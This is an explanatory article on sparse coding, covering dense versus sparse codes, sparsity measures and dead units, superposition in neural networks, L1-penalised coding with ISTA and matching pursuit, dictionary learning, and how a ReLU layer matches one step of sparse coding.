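# Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and noise-driven sparsity in neural networks

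## What it means for a representation to be sparse

Sparse coding represents each item of data with a few elements from a large set. A photograph of a street might need a few dozen small edges and patches out of thousands, and a photograph of a forest would need a different few dozen. The idea began in neuroscience and signal processing. Machine-learning researchers now use it to look for interpretable structure inside language models, with a kind of network called a sparse autoencoder. They have also found that some networks become sparse without any penalty on activity, because their training data contained random noise. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) gives the example of a brain that represents a lion sparsely by encoding its image with 10 neurons out of 10,000.

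### Layers, activations and autoencoders

An artificial neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (many papers call them neurons), and each unit does a small sum. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the activation, which is the number that the unit passes on. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a layer with input x, weight matrix W and bias vector b:

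z = Wx + b, and h = ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

For a unit with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the input (2, 1) gives a pre-activation and an activation of 0.5. The input (1, 2) gives a pre-activation of −1.5 and an activation of 0. The bias works as a threshold, so the more negative it is, the better the input has to match the weights before the unit becomes active.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder layer like the one above computes the hidden activations h, and a decoder with its own weights and biases computes a reconstruction, W′h + b′. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction. Copying is trivial if the hidden layer can pass everything through, so what an autoencoder learns depends on how copying is made harder. The hidden layer may be narrow, a penalty may keep most of its units inactive, or noise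 may corrupt the input.

### Dense, sparse and local codes

Suppose a layer must tell apart eight items: a circle, a square, a triangle and a star, each in red or blue. Suppose also that each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Here are three codes that can tell the items apart. In the six-unit code, the units stand for red, blue, circle, square, triangle and star, in that order.

| Item | Dense code, 3 units | Sparse code, 6 units | Local code, 8 units |
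|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 000 | 10 1000 | 10000000 |
| red square | 011 | 10 0100 | 01000000 |
| red triangle | 101 | 10 0010 | 00100000 |
| red star | 110 | 10 0001 | 00010000 |
| blue circle | 001 | 01 1000 | 00001000 |
| blue square | 010 | 01 0100 | 00000100 |
| blue triangle | 100 | 01 0010 | 00000010 |
| blue star | 111 | 01 0001 | 00000001 |
| average share of units on | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/8 |

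The dense code is compact, because N on/off units can form 2^N patterns, but it is hard to read. Under this assignment an item is red when an even number of units is on, so any one or two units carry no information about colour, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the three units can separate red from blue. A different assignment could reserve one unit for colour, but the four shapes would then have to share the other two. The code also fails when two items are present at once. Turning on every unit used by either a red star (110) or a blue circle (001) gives 111, which is the pattern for a blue star.

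A local code is trivial to read and can represent any number of its items at once. A network can also learn something new about one item without disturbing what it has learnt about the others. But eight units can represent at most eight items, and learning doesn't generalise between them. The red circle and the red square share no units, so what the network learns about one doesn't help with the other.

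The six-unit code falls in between. One unit indicates whether the item is red, and whatever a network learns through that unit carries over to all four red shapes. Some interference remains, because a red circle shown with a blue square turns on the same four units (red, blue, circle and square) as a red square shown with a blue circle. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls such unintended items "ghosts" and notes that they become more common as the share of active units rises.

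The benefit of this compromise is clearer with more than eight items. With 100 units, a local code can represent 100 items and a dense code about 10^30. A code with exactly five units on can represent about 75 million. Two items together turn on at most ten units, and only 252 of the 75 million patterns fit within those ten. Most of the dense code's extra capacity is of no use to a brain. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, observe that giving every moment of a lifetime its own pattern would take only about 40 extra neurons. Dense codes are also worse for associative memory, which can store far fewer dense patterns than sparse ones.

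Sparseness alone does not make a code readable, though. Six units form fifteen possible pairs, and one could assign eight of these pairs to the eight items at random. Each item would still activate a third of the units, but no unit would stand for red any longer, and similar items would no longer have similar codes. Földiák draws this contrast too, and he considers what the components stand for much more important than how many of them are active.

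Neuroscientists have two main reasons to expect sparse firing in brains, efficient representation and energy use. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons represent the natural environment with as little redundancy and as few spikes as possible. Natural scenes fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so neurons tuned to the combinations that recur can describe most scenes with few of them active. On energy, Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated that spikes account for 47% of the energy in their budget, and predicted codes with at most 15% of neurons active at once. The 15% is a prediction based on energy efficiency, not a measurement, though later papers cite it as an estimate of how many neurons fire. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the budget from rats to humans.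 *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* gives his figure as under 1% and rejects it because he used the energy per spike of cold-blooded animals. Some researchers doubt this reasoning about sparse firing altogether. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that very sparse codes generalise poorly, and that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the fast learning and large memory usually credited to sparseness. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, suggest that the need to cope with noise may be the main cause of sparsity, and the energy saving a side benefit.

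### Measuring sparsity, and the trouble with dead units

Real activations are rarely just on or off, so their sparsity can be measured in more than one way. A layer with the activations (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) has an L0, the number of non-zero values, of 2 and an L1, the sum of the absolute values, of 4. L0 is closer to what people mean by sparse, but it changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly and often uses L1 instead. A layer can have a lower L1 than another and still be less sparse by L0. For example, six activations of 0.5 have an L1 of only 3 but an L0 of 6.

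The ReLU gives exact zeros, so counting non-zero values works well with it. Smoother functions such as the GELU do not give exact zeros, so Bricken and colleagues counted a GELU unit as off when its value was below an arbitrary cut-off of 0.0001. All of these measures concern activations. Weight sparsity, where a network has few non-zero weights, is a different property, although it can make the network's units less active.

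Dividing L0 by the number of units gives the share of units active for one input (here 2/6), which neuroscientists call population sparseness. Lifetime sparseness, or selectivity, is their term for the share of inputs that activate a given unit. Foldiak and Endres point out that for on/off units, average population sparseness and average lifetime sparseness must be equal, since both are the fraction of active entries in the same table of inputs against units.

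Very different patterns of activity can have the same averages. Suppose there are four inputs and four units, and four of the sixteen input-unit pairs are active, or 25% by either average. Each input might activate a different unit, one input might activate all four units while the others activate none, or every input might activate the same single unit. A reader can tell all four inputs apart only in the first case.

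A dead unit is one that is zero for every input in the data. Dead units are a common fault, and the layer with one busy unit and three silent ones is a small example. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on noisy image data and kept training long after the error and the mean number of active units had settled. The share of dead units then climbed from about zero to 92%, leaving 80 live units.

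Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, 920 of them dead, and each input activates 40 of the other 80. Only 4% of the units are active for each input, so the layer looks very sparse. Deleting the dead units would not change the output for any input in the data, but 50% of the remaining units would then be active. Now suppose that all 1,000 units are alive and each input activates a different set of 40. This layer also has an L0 of 40 and 4% of its units active, but it has no dead units that could be deleted to leave a smaller, dense layer.

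Bricken and colleagues call sparsity from dead units "misleading" for this reason. They report that an L1 penalty on activations killed most of the units in their comparison networks, and that the same happened in their own noise-trained networks after long enough training with Adam, a widely used optimiser. In the 1,000-unit run, the mean number of active units settled before units began to die, so it did not reveal the problem. Counting how many inputs activate each unit does, but a unit is only dead relative to the data used. One that stays at zero for 10,000 inputs may respond to something that appears once in a million.

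In neuroscience, an experimenter who cannot find what a neuron responds to usually gives up and moves to the next one, so the most selective neurons are left out of the sample. According to Földiák, this strongly biases any estimate of how selective cortical neurons are.

### Features in superposition

Units in trained networks often do not have a single meaning, as each unit in the six-unit code did. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word feature for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. They admit that the term is hard to define satisfactorily, and they use several definitions. Their main assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. If two features with direction vectors W₁ and W₂ are present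 with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. If two features in a two-unit layer lie at right angles to each other but along the diagonals, both units respond to both features. This kind of polysemanticity is harmless, and rotating the axes would remove it. Rotation doesn't help when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

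A layer with two dimensions can represent three features as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a clock face, pointing to 12, 4 and 8, so that each is 120 degrees from the others. The reading for a feature is the inner product of the layer's activations with that feature's arrow. If only the 12 o'clock feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which recovers all three strengths exactly. If the features at 12 and 4 are both present at strength 1, their readings are both 1/2 and the third is −1, so the ReLU leaves the right two features at half their true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

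So the arrangement works well only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small model that compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). They generated artificial features and varied how often each was zero. When five features of unequal importance were nearly always present, a model with two dimensions kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the model represented more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. Without the ReLU it never did so, however rare the features were. For three equally important and rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle on the clock face.

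"Sparse" here describes the features, which are rarely present, while the units can be active all the time. Because the features are rare, a narrow layer can store many of them by sharing units, which makes its activations dense and polysemantic. The toy-model paper described how far this holds in other networks as very unclear.

### Three things called sparse

The literature uses the word "sparse" for three different things. The first, classical sparse coding, is a model of data in which a few of many possible causes produce each image or sound. The aim is to find those causes, as Bruno Olshausen and David Field did for natural images in 1996. This problem can be stated and solved without a neural network.

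Activation sparsity is a property of a trained network, measured by counting its active units. It may result from a penalty, from noise in training, or from most of the units being dead. Sparsity alone does not establish whether the active units mean anything, as the randomly dealt pairs showed.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the activations of another, narrower network to help them understand it. They hope to undo superposition and give each feature its own unit. Bricken compares a language model's activations to a stack of printed transparencies, in which every picture is present but hard to make out, and the autoencoder to a way of pulling the sheets apart. People who inspect AI systems want to find particular causes, such as why a model refused a harmless request or whether an answer was shaped to please the user. Dense, overlapping activations make such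 causes hard to isolate. The problem was still open in 2025. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe the spurious connections that overlapping features create as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, beyond its behaviour on one example at a time.

Training a sparse autoencoder pushes most of its hidden units to zero, whatever the data look like. Sparse activations in the autoencoder are therefore no evidence that the network under study represents anything sparsely, or that the autoencoder's units match the features the network uses.

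## Sparse coding as a search for the fewest causes

Simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond best to an edge or a bar in one small part of the visual field, at a particular orientation and scale. Several groups tried to explain this by training algorithms on natural images, but before 1996 no algorithm had learned a full set of filters with all three properties. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) obtained such a set by requiring only that the filters together preserve the information in each image and that each image need only a few of them.

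### One input, several explanations

Olshausen and Field modelled a small patch of an image as a sum of parts:

x = Da + noise

Here x is the list of the patch's n pixel values. The dictionary D is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Each column dᵢ is an atom, itself a small image. The code a is a list of m coefficients, and Da is the sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, in which each atom is multiplied by its coefficient. The noise term covers whatever the atoms don't reproduce. Real images don't quite fit this model, because objects in a photograph hide one another rather than adding together.

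If there are more atoms than dimensions, the dictionary is overcomplete, and any input it can reproduce has infinitely many codes. Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997) argued in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* that such dictionaries can approximate the data's distribution better. But one then needs a rule for choosing among the codes.

Three atoms in a plane are enough to show the difficulty. Each has length 1, and they point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

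d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.866)

Adding d₁ and d₃ gives exactly d₂. So if the input is x = d₂, the code (0, 1, 0) reproduces it with one atom and the code (1, 0, 1) reproduces it with two. Any code of the form (t, 1 − t, t) works as well, and most of these use all three. (Reversing d₂ would turn the three atoms into the triangle of arrows on the clock face in the previous section.)

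Sparse coding picks (0, 1, 0). This choice relies on causes being rare and independent. Suppose each atom is either absent or present at strength 1, and each is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. Then d₂ occurs alone in 8.1% of inputs (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), while d₁ and d₃ occur together without d₂ in 0.9% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). Both cases produce the same input, so the one-atom answer is right nine times out of ten. If d₁ and d₃ tended to occur together, that answer could be wrong most of the time. The input doesn't show which atoms produced it, and sparse coding returns d₂ in either case.

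### Why the penalty depends on the noise

The most direct rule would be to count the non-zero coefficients and find the smallest number that reproduces the input well enough. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 atoms out of 1,000, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. The usual objective uses the L1 instead:

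E(a) = ½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much error to accept in return for a smaller norm.

This formula can look arbitrary, but it follows from two assumptions about where the data come from. The first is that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every dimension, so that the probability density of x for a given code is proportional to exp(−‖x − Da‖²/2σ²). The other is that each coefficient independently follows a Laplace distribution of scale b, with density (1/2b) exp(−|aᵢ|/b). This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and the average size of a coefficient under it is b. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the input is proportional to the product of the two densities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so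 the most probable code is the one that minimises

‖x − Da‖²/2σ² + ‖a‖₁/b

Multiplying everything by σ² doesn't move the minimum, and it gives

½‖x − Da‖² + (σ²/b)‖a‖₁

which is the objective above with λ = σ²/b.

*Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) set out this interpretation, building on a remark by Harpur and Prager. It has λ = 2σ²β because it leaves out the ½ and writes β where the formula here has 1/b. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) derives the same objective from a Laplace prior but uses λ for 1/σ², so a larger λ there means less noise and a weaker preference for sparse codes.

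A coefficient drawn from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero. The exact zeros appear because sparse coding keeps only the single most probable code, and because of the shape of the penalty. With one atom d of length 1, write z for its inner product with the input, d·x. The objective is then ½(z − a)² + λ|a| plus a constant. For positive a its slope is a − z + λ, which is zero at a = z − λ. If z is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every positive a, and the best choice is a = 0. Negative values work the same way. This gives the soft threshold:

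S(z) = z − λ if z > λ, z + λ if z < −λ, and 0 otherwise

The L1 penalty falls by λ for each unit by which a coefficient shrinks, however small the coefficient already is, so it can push the coefficient all the way to zero. A Gaussian prior gives a penalty on squares instead. That penalty falls by less and less per unit as the coefficient approaches zero, so it shrinks the coefficient without making it zero. Lewicki and Olshausen note that with a Gaussian prior the code becomes a linear function of the image.

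Olshausen and Field produced their published filters with a different penalty, log(1 + a²), which corresponds to a Cauchy prior. This penalty is flat at zero, so most of their coefficients would have been close to zero without reaching it. They report that |a| gave qualitatively similar results.

Because λ = σ²/b, doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the threshold. Suppose b = 0.3 and the dictionary contains four atoms at right angles to one another, in which case the soft threshold applies to each inner product separately. The same input then gets a different code at each noise level:

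| Standard deviation of noise, σ | λ = σ²/b | Inner products with the atoms | Code | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5, 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.5, −0.2, 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5, 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

An inner product of 0.8 is good evidence for an atom when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, but weak evidence when the standard deviation is 0.6. The higher threshold makes the second code sparser. If λ stays fixed, more noise makes the code less sparse. At σ = 0.3 and λ = 0.3, an atom that contributes nothing to the input still gets a non-zero coefficient 32% of the time. If σ rises to 0.6 with λ unchanged, that figure rises to 62%. Raising λ to 1.2 reduces it to just under 5%, but also removes atoms that were weakly present.

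### Iterative soft thresholding

When atoms overlap, one can't treat each coefficient separately. The standard remedy is to apply the soft threshold many times, with a small correction before each application. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2003), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, analysed this method, now usually known as ISTA, for problems in which one tries to work back from indirect measurements to their source. For sparse coding, *Towards understanding residual and dilated dense neural networks via convolutional sparse coding* writes out an update equivalent to this one:

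a ← S( a + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Da) ), with threshold λ/L

Each round has four steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction Da from the input. What is left is the residual.
2. Take the inner product of every atom with the residual.
3. Add 1/L times that inner product to the atom's coefficient.
4. Apply the soft threshold, using λ/L in place of λ.

Steps 1 to 3 take an ordinary gradient step on the reconstruction error, and step 4 accounts for the penalty. The constant L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, the matrix of inner products between atoms. Dividing by L keeps each update small enough that the objective never rises.

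In the three-atom example L is 1.5. Take x = d₂ and λ = 0.2, and start with every coefficient at zero. The inner products with the input are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Two-thirds of these is 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, and subtracting the threshold of 0.13 leaves the first row of this table:

| Round | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
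| 4 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The code converges to (0, 0.8, 0), which is the minimum. The residual is 0.2d₂, and its inner products with the atoms are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising a₁ or a₃ from zero would reduce the error term at a rate of 0.1 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so the objective would rise. For a₂ the two rates are equal, so changing it in either direction would not lower the objective.

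The input contained d₂ at strength 1, but the code gives it a coefficient of 0.8, an underestimate called L1 shrinkage. The objective is 0.18 for (0, 0.8, 0) and 0.20 for the exact code (0, 1, 0), because raising the coefficient from 0.8 to 1 increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. The objective for the two-atom code (1, 0, 1) is 0.40. For any λ below 1, the best code is (0, 1 − λ, 0), so a larger λ in this range selects the same atom but underestimates its coefficient more. A common fix is to use the L1 penalty only to choose the atoms, then refit their coefficients without it.

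### Explaining away

In the example, d₁ has an inner product of 0.5 with the input, well over the threshold of 0.2, yet its final coefficient is zero. If one simply applied the soft threshold to the three inner products, the result would be (0.3, 0.8, 0.3), with every atom active and a reconstruction of 1.1d₂, which is too large. (A single network layer does something close to this, as the next section discusses.)

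The difference comes from step 2, in which ISTA compares the atoms with the residual and not with the input. Written out for atom i, the inner product is

dᵢ·(x − Da) = dᵢ·x − aᵢ − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)aⱼ, summing over all the other atoms j

Each active atom lowers the evidence for every atom that overlaps with it, in proportion to the overlap and to its own coefficient. Once a₂ has reached 0.8, it accounts for most of what d₁ and d₃ had in common with the input. Statisticians call this explaining away. A wet lawn suggests rain, but much less so once one knows that the sprinkler was on. The same overlap terms appear in the equation that Olshausen and Field used to find their coefficients. If an overlap is negative, as it is between d₁ and d₃, each atom instead raises the evidence for the other.

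As a result, an atom's coefficient depends on which other atoms are in the dictionary and how active they are. The code is not linear in the input, even though the reconstruction Da is linear in the code. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, suggest that this may explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists observe in simple cells. In their 1996 experiment, they also mapped how each coefficient responded to single spots of light. The maps were very similar to the atoms but not identical. Olshausen and Field attributed the main difference to sparsification, which makes a unit more selective.

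### Orthogonal matching pursuit

A different approach is to add atoms one at a time. Orthogonal matching pursuit begins with an empty code and a residual equal to the input, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value, and add it to the chosen set.
2. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms together by least squares.
3. Subtract the new reconstruction from the input to get a new residual.
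4. Stop if the residual is small enough or the set has reached its maximum size.

After step 2 the residual is at right angles to every chosen atom, so the method never picks the same atom twice. The older matching pursuit sets only the newest coefficient, so it may have to pick the same atom several times.

For x = d₂, the inner products are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The method picks d₂, fits a coefficient of 1, and stops with no residual, giving the code (0, 1, 0). The coefficient is not shrunk because the method does not penalize coefficient size. Explaining away happens here too, through the subtraction in step 3.

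The drawback of matching pursuit is that it can't discard an atom it has chosen. Suppose the input is d₁ + 0.9d₃. Its inner products with the three atoms are 0.55, 0.95 and 0.40, so the method again starts with d₂, even though d₂ wasn't used to produce the input. ISTA can reverse an early choice, as it did with a₁ and a₃ in the table, but it needs many rounds and a value for λ. Matching pursuit only needs a limit on the number of atoms or on the error.

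### When the sparsest code is unique

The input d₁ + 0.9d₃ has a more basic problem than the choice of algorithm. Three different two-atom codes reproduce it exactly:

| Code | Non-zero coefficients | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0.9) | 2 | 1.9 |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 2 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1, −0.1) | 2 | 1.1 |

All three codes use the same number of atoms. Their L1 norms differ, but the norm is lowest for (0.1, 0.9, 0) and highest for the code that generated the input.

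Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review work on when the sparsest code is unique and when one can find it efficiently. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, treated dictionaries of any kind, where earlier work had covered those made of exactly two orthogonal bases. The simplest condition uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. If a code reproduces the input exactly and has fewer than

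(1 + 1/μ)/2

non-zero coefficients, then it is the sparsest code for that input, and no other code is equally sparse.

To prove this, suppose two different codes reproduce the same input. Their difference v then satisfies Dv = 0. Let s be the number of non-zero entries in v, and let vᵢ be the largest of them in absolute value. Taking the inner product of Dv with dᵢ gives vᵢ = −Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)vⱼ, where the sum has s − 1 non-zero terms. None of these can exceed μ|vᵢ| in size, so |vᵢ| ≤ (s − 1)μ|vᵢ|, and therefore s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The two codes must have at least that many non-zero coefficients between them, so if one has fewer than half of this number, the other has more than half.

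For the three atoms, μ is 0.5, the lowest possible value for three directions in a plane. The bound is 1.5, so it covers only one-atom codes. No guarantee could cover larger codes here, because any two of the three atoms can reproduce any point in the plane.

Low coherence also helps with finding the sparsest code. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gave a condition under which two practical methods, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit, both recover the sparsest code of an exactly sparse input. A sufficiently incoherent dictionary satisfies this condition. Basis pursuit picks the code with the smallest L1 norm among all codes that reproduce the input exactly. Noise rules out exact recovery, but if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary incoherent enough, the error in the sparsest approximation is at most a constant multiple of the noise level.

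In practice, these guarantees cover only very sparse codes. With 512 atoms in 256 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.044, so even the best possible dictionary of that size has a guarantee only for codes of up to 11 atoms. A learned dictionary usually has a much higher μ. Two atoms that represent the same edge at slightly different positions might have an inner product of 0.9, and that one pair reduces the bound for the whole dictionary to one atom. A code above the bound may still be the sparsest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

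The restricted isometry property, due to Candès and colleagues, is a less crude condition than coherence. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as requiring any k atoms to be nearly orthogonal as a group. For every code z with at most k non-zero coefficients, the squared length of Dz must lie between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times the squared length of z, for some small δ. Computing coherence only requires comparing every pair of atoms, whereas checking the restricted isometry property directly requires going through every group of k atoms, which is infeasible for a large dictionary.

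### Learning the atoms

Engineers long designed their dictionaries by hand, for example from waves of different frequencies or from wavelets, which are short waves confined to one place. Dictionary learning fits the atoms to the data. Olshausen and Field alternated between two steps. With the atoms fixed, they found a code for each patch. Then, with the codes fixed, they changed the atoms to reduce the remaining error:

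change in dᵢ = η × average of aᵢ(x − Da)

where η is a small learning rate. Each atom moves towards the residuals of the patches that use it, and most towards those that use it strongly. An atom that is inactive for a patch learns nothing from it. The penalty doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the atoms through the errors it leaves in the reconstruction. Olshausen describes the result as a set of atoms that can tolerate sparsification with the least error.

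The update has the flaw that it can lengthen an atom that already has the right direction. In the three-atom example, x = d₂ gives the code (0, 0.8, 0) and the residual 0.2d₂, so the change in d₂ points along d₂ itself. Longer atoms allow smaller coefficients, which lower the penalty. Doubling every atom and halving every coefficient, for example, halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Without a limit on their length, the atoms would grow forever and the penalty would stop having any effect.

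Most later methods fix every atom at length 1. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the lengths during training to keep the variance of every coefficient equal, a step that Olshausen called "rather ad hoc". Lewicki and Olshausen attributed the need for this step to the use of only the best code for each image. A full probabilistic treatment would judge a dictionary by the total probability of the images, summed over all possible codes. When atoms are long, a small change in a coefficient changes the image a great deal, so fewer neighbouring codes fit well and the total falls. Lewicki and Olshausen approximated this total with a Gaussian around the best code, which added a term to the learning rule that made the separate rescaling unnecessary.

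Every image has exactly one code, and no search is needed, if the dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions, the atoms are linearly independent, and there is no noise. Olshausen showed that dictionary learning is then the same problem as independent component analysis, in the form Bell and Sejnowski published in 1995.

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and colleagues, 2006) also alternates between codes and atoms, but it replaces the small gradient steps with an exact fit of one atom at a time. It first finds a code with at most k atoms for every input, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit. For each atom, it then collects the inputs that use the atom and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, which leaves the part that this atom has to account for. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives the direction and coefficients that best fit this remainder. This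 direction, which has length 1, becomes the new atom, and the new coefficients replace the old ones. Inputs that didn't use the atom still don't, so the codes stay sparse. The method generalises k-means clustering, which represents every input by a single cluster centre.

### Edges from natural images

Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They first filtered the images to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail and to remove the finest detail, which left the patches with fewer effective dimensions than their 256 pixels. The atoms began as random patterns and were stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

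Nearly all the learned atoms resembled short edges or bars, each confined to one part of the patch, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that extend across the whole patch. These patterns look the same when the images' phases are scrambled, which destroys edges but keeps the amount of detail at each scale.

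The codes became sparser as the atoms improved. Kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, rose from 7 with the random atoms to 20 with the learned ones under the same penalty. The mean squared error was 10% of the images' variance. The atoms' measurements also roughly resembled those of simple cells. The atoms responded to a band of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide on average, against about 1.5 for the cells, and were 1.3 times as long as wide, against about 2.

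Olshausen and Field wrote that the result should not be surprising, since natural images contain localised, oriented structures. They claimed that the two requirements are sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. That leaves open whether the cortex arrives at these properties in the same way, and they listed direction selectivity and the more complex responses of later visual areas as still unexplained. Lewicki and Olshausen later trained dictionaries with one and two atoms per pixel on 12-by-12-pixel patches. The larger dictionary sampled positions, orientations and scales more densely.

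### Recovering a dictionary

The coherence bound applies to the code of a single input when the dictionary is already known. When the atoms are also unknown, a single input does not help, because an atom equal to x would reproduce it with one coefficient. Finding the atoms requires many inputs that combine them in different ways. If d₁ and d₃ always occurred together at equal strength, no amount of data could distinguish the pair from the single atom d₂. Nelson and colleagues therefore assume, in their proof that a dictionary can be recovered, that no two atoms always occur together.

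Even in the best case, the data determine the atoms only up to their order and sign, because the reconstruction stays the same if two atoms are swapped along with their coefficients, or if an atom and its coefficient both change sign. Learning the atoms and codes together is also harder than finding one with the other fixed. With either fixed, every local minimum of the L1 objective is a global one, but this isn't true when both can change, so an algorithm that alternates between them can settle on a dictionary that isn't the best one.

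Olshausen and Field tested whether their algorithm could recover a known dictionary by making artificial images from sparse combinations of single pixels, gratings, or overlapping Gabor functions (waves that fade out from a centre). Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the components in all three cases. The same test can't be run on natural images or on the features inside a language model, because nobody has a list of the true components.

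Even the right dictionary may not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that uses different atoms for some of the same inputs. In the example of three atoms in the plane, someone who knew all three exactly still couldn't tell which two had produced d₁ + 0.9d₃.

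## When a network layer performs sparse coding

A network layer computes its output in one pass, while ISTA, the iterative thresholding method, took eight rounds to converge to a code for three atoms in a plane. But the two calculations are closely related, because the first round of ISTA is a ReLU layer.

### The first round of ISTA

Suppose ISTA starts with every coefficient at zero. The reconstruction Da is then zero, so the residual is the whole input x, and the first update is

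a = S((1/L) Dᵀx), with threshold λ/L

If the coefficients may not be negative, the soft threshold becomes max(0, z − λ/L), and the update simplifies to

a = (1/L) ReLU(Dᵀx − λ)

This is the layer ReLU(Wx + b) with W = Dᵀ and b = −λ, apart from the constant factor 1/L. Each unit's incoming weights are one atom, and the negative bias is the threshold. For the three-atom dictionary with x = d₂ and λ = 0.2, the layer outputs (0.3, 0.8, 0.3). Dividing by L = 1.5 gives (0.20, 0.53, 0.20), the first row of the ISTA table.

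Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, built a theory of deep networks on this identity. They treat each layer's code as a signal that the next layer's dictionary can represent sparsely, so a network's forward pass is a series of thresholding steps, one per layer. They also show that ruling out negative coefficients doesn't limit what a dictionary can represent, since it can contain both an atom and its negative. But including both takes two units where one signed coefficient would do. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", which need separate units if activations can't be negative.

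If the atoms are orthonormal (each of length 1 and all at right angles), a single step gives the exact code. DᵀD is then the identity matrix, so the squared error expands to

‖x − Da‖² = ‖Dᵀx − a‖² + ‖x‖² − ‖Dᵀx‖²

The last two terms don't depend on a. The rest of the objective splits into a separate problem for each unit:

½(dᵢ·x − aᵢ)² + λaᵢ, with aᵢ ≥ 0

This is the one-atom problem that gives the soft threshold, and if aᵢ can't be negative, its solution is aᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ·x − λ). L is 1 for such a dictionary, and a second iteration of ISTA would not change the result.

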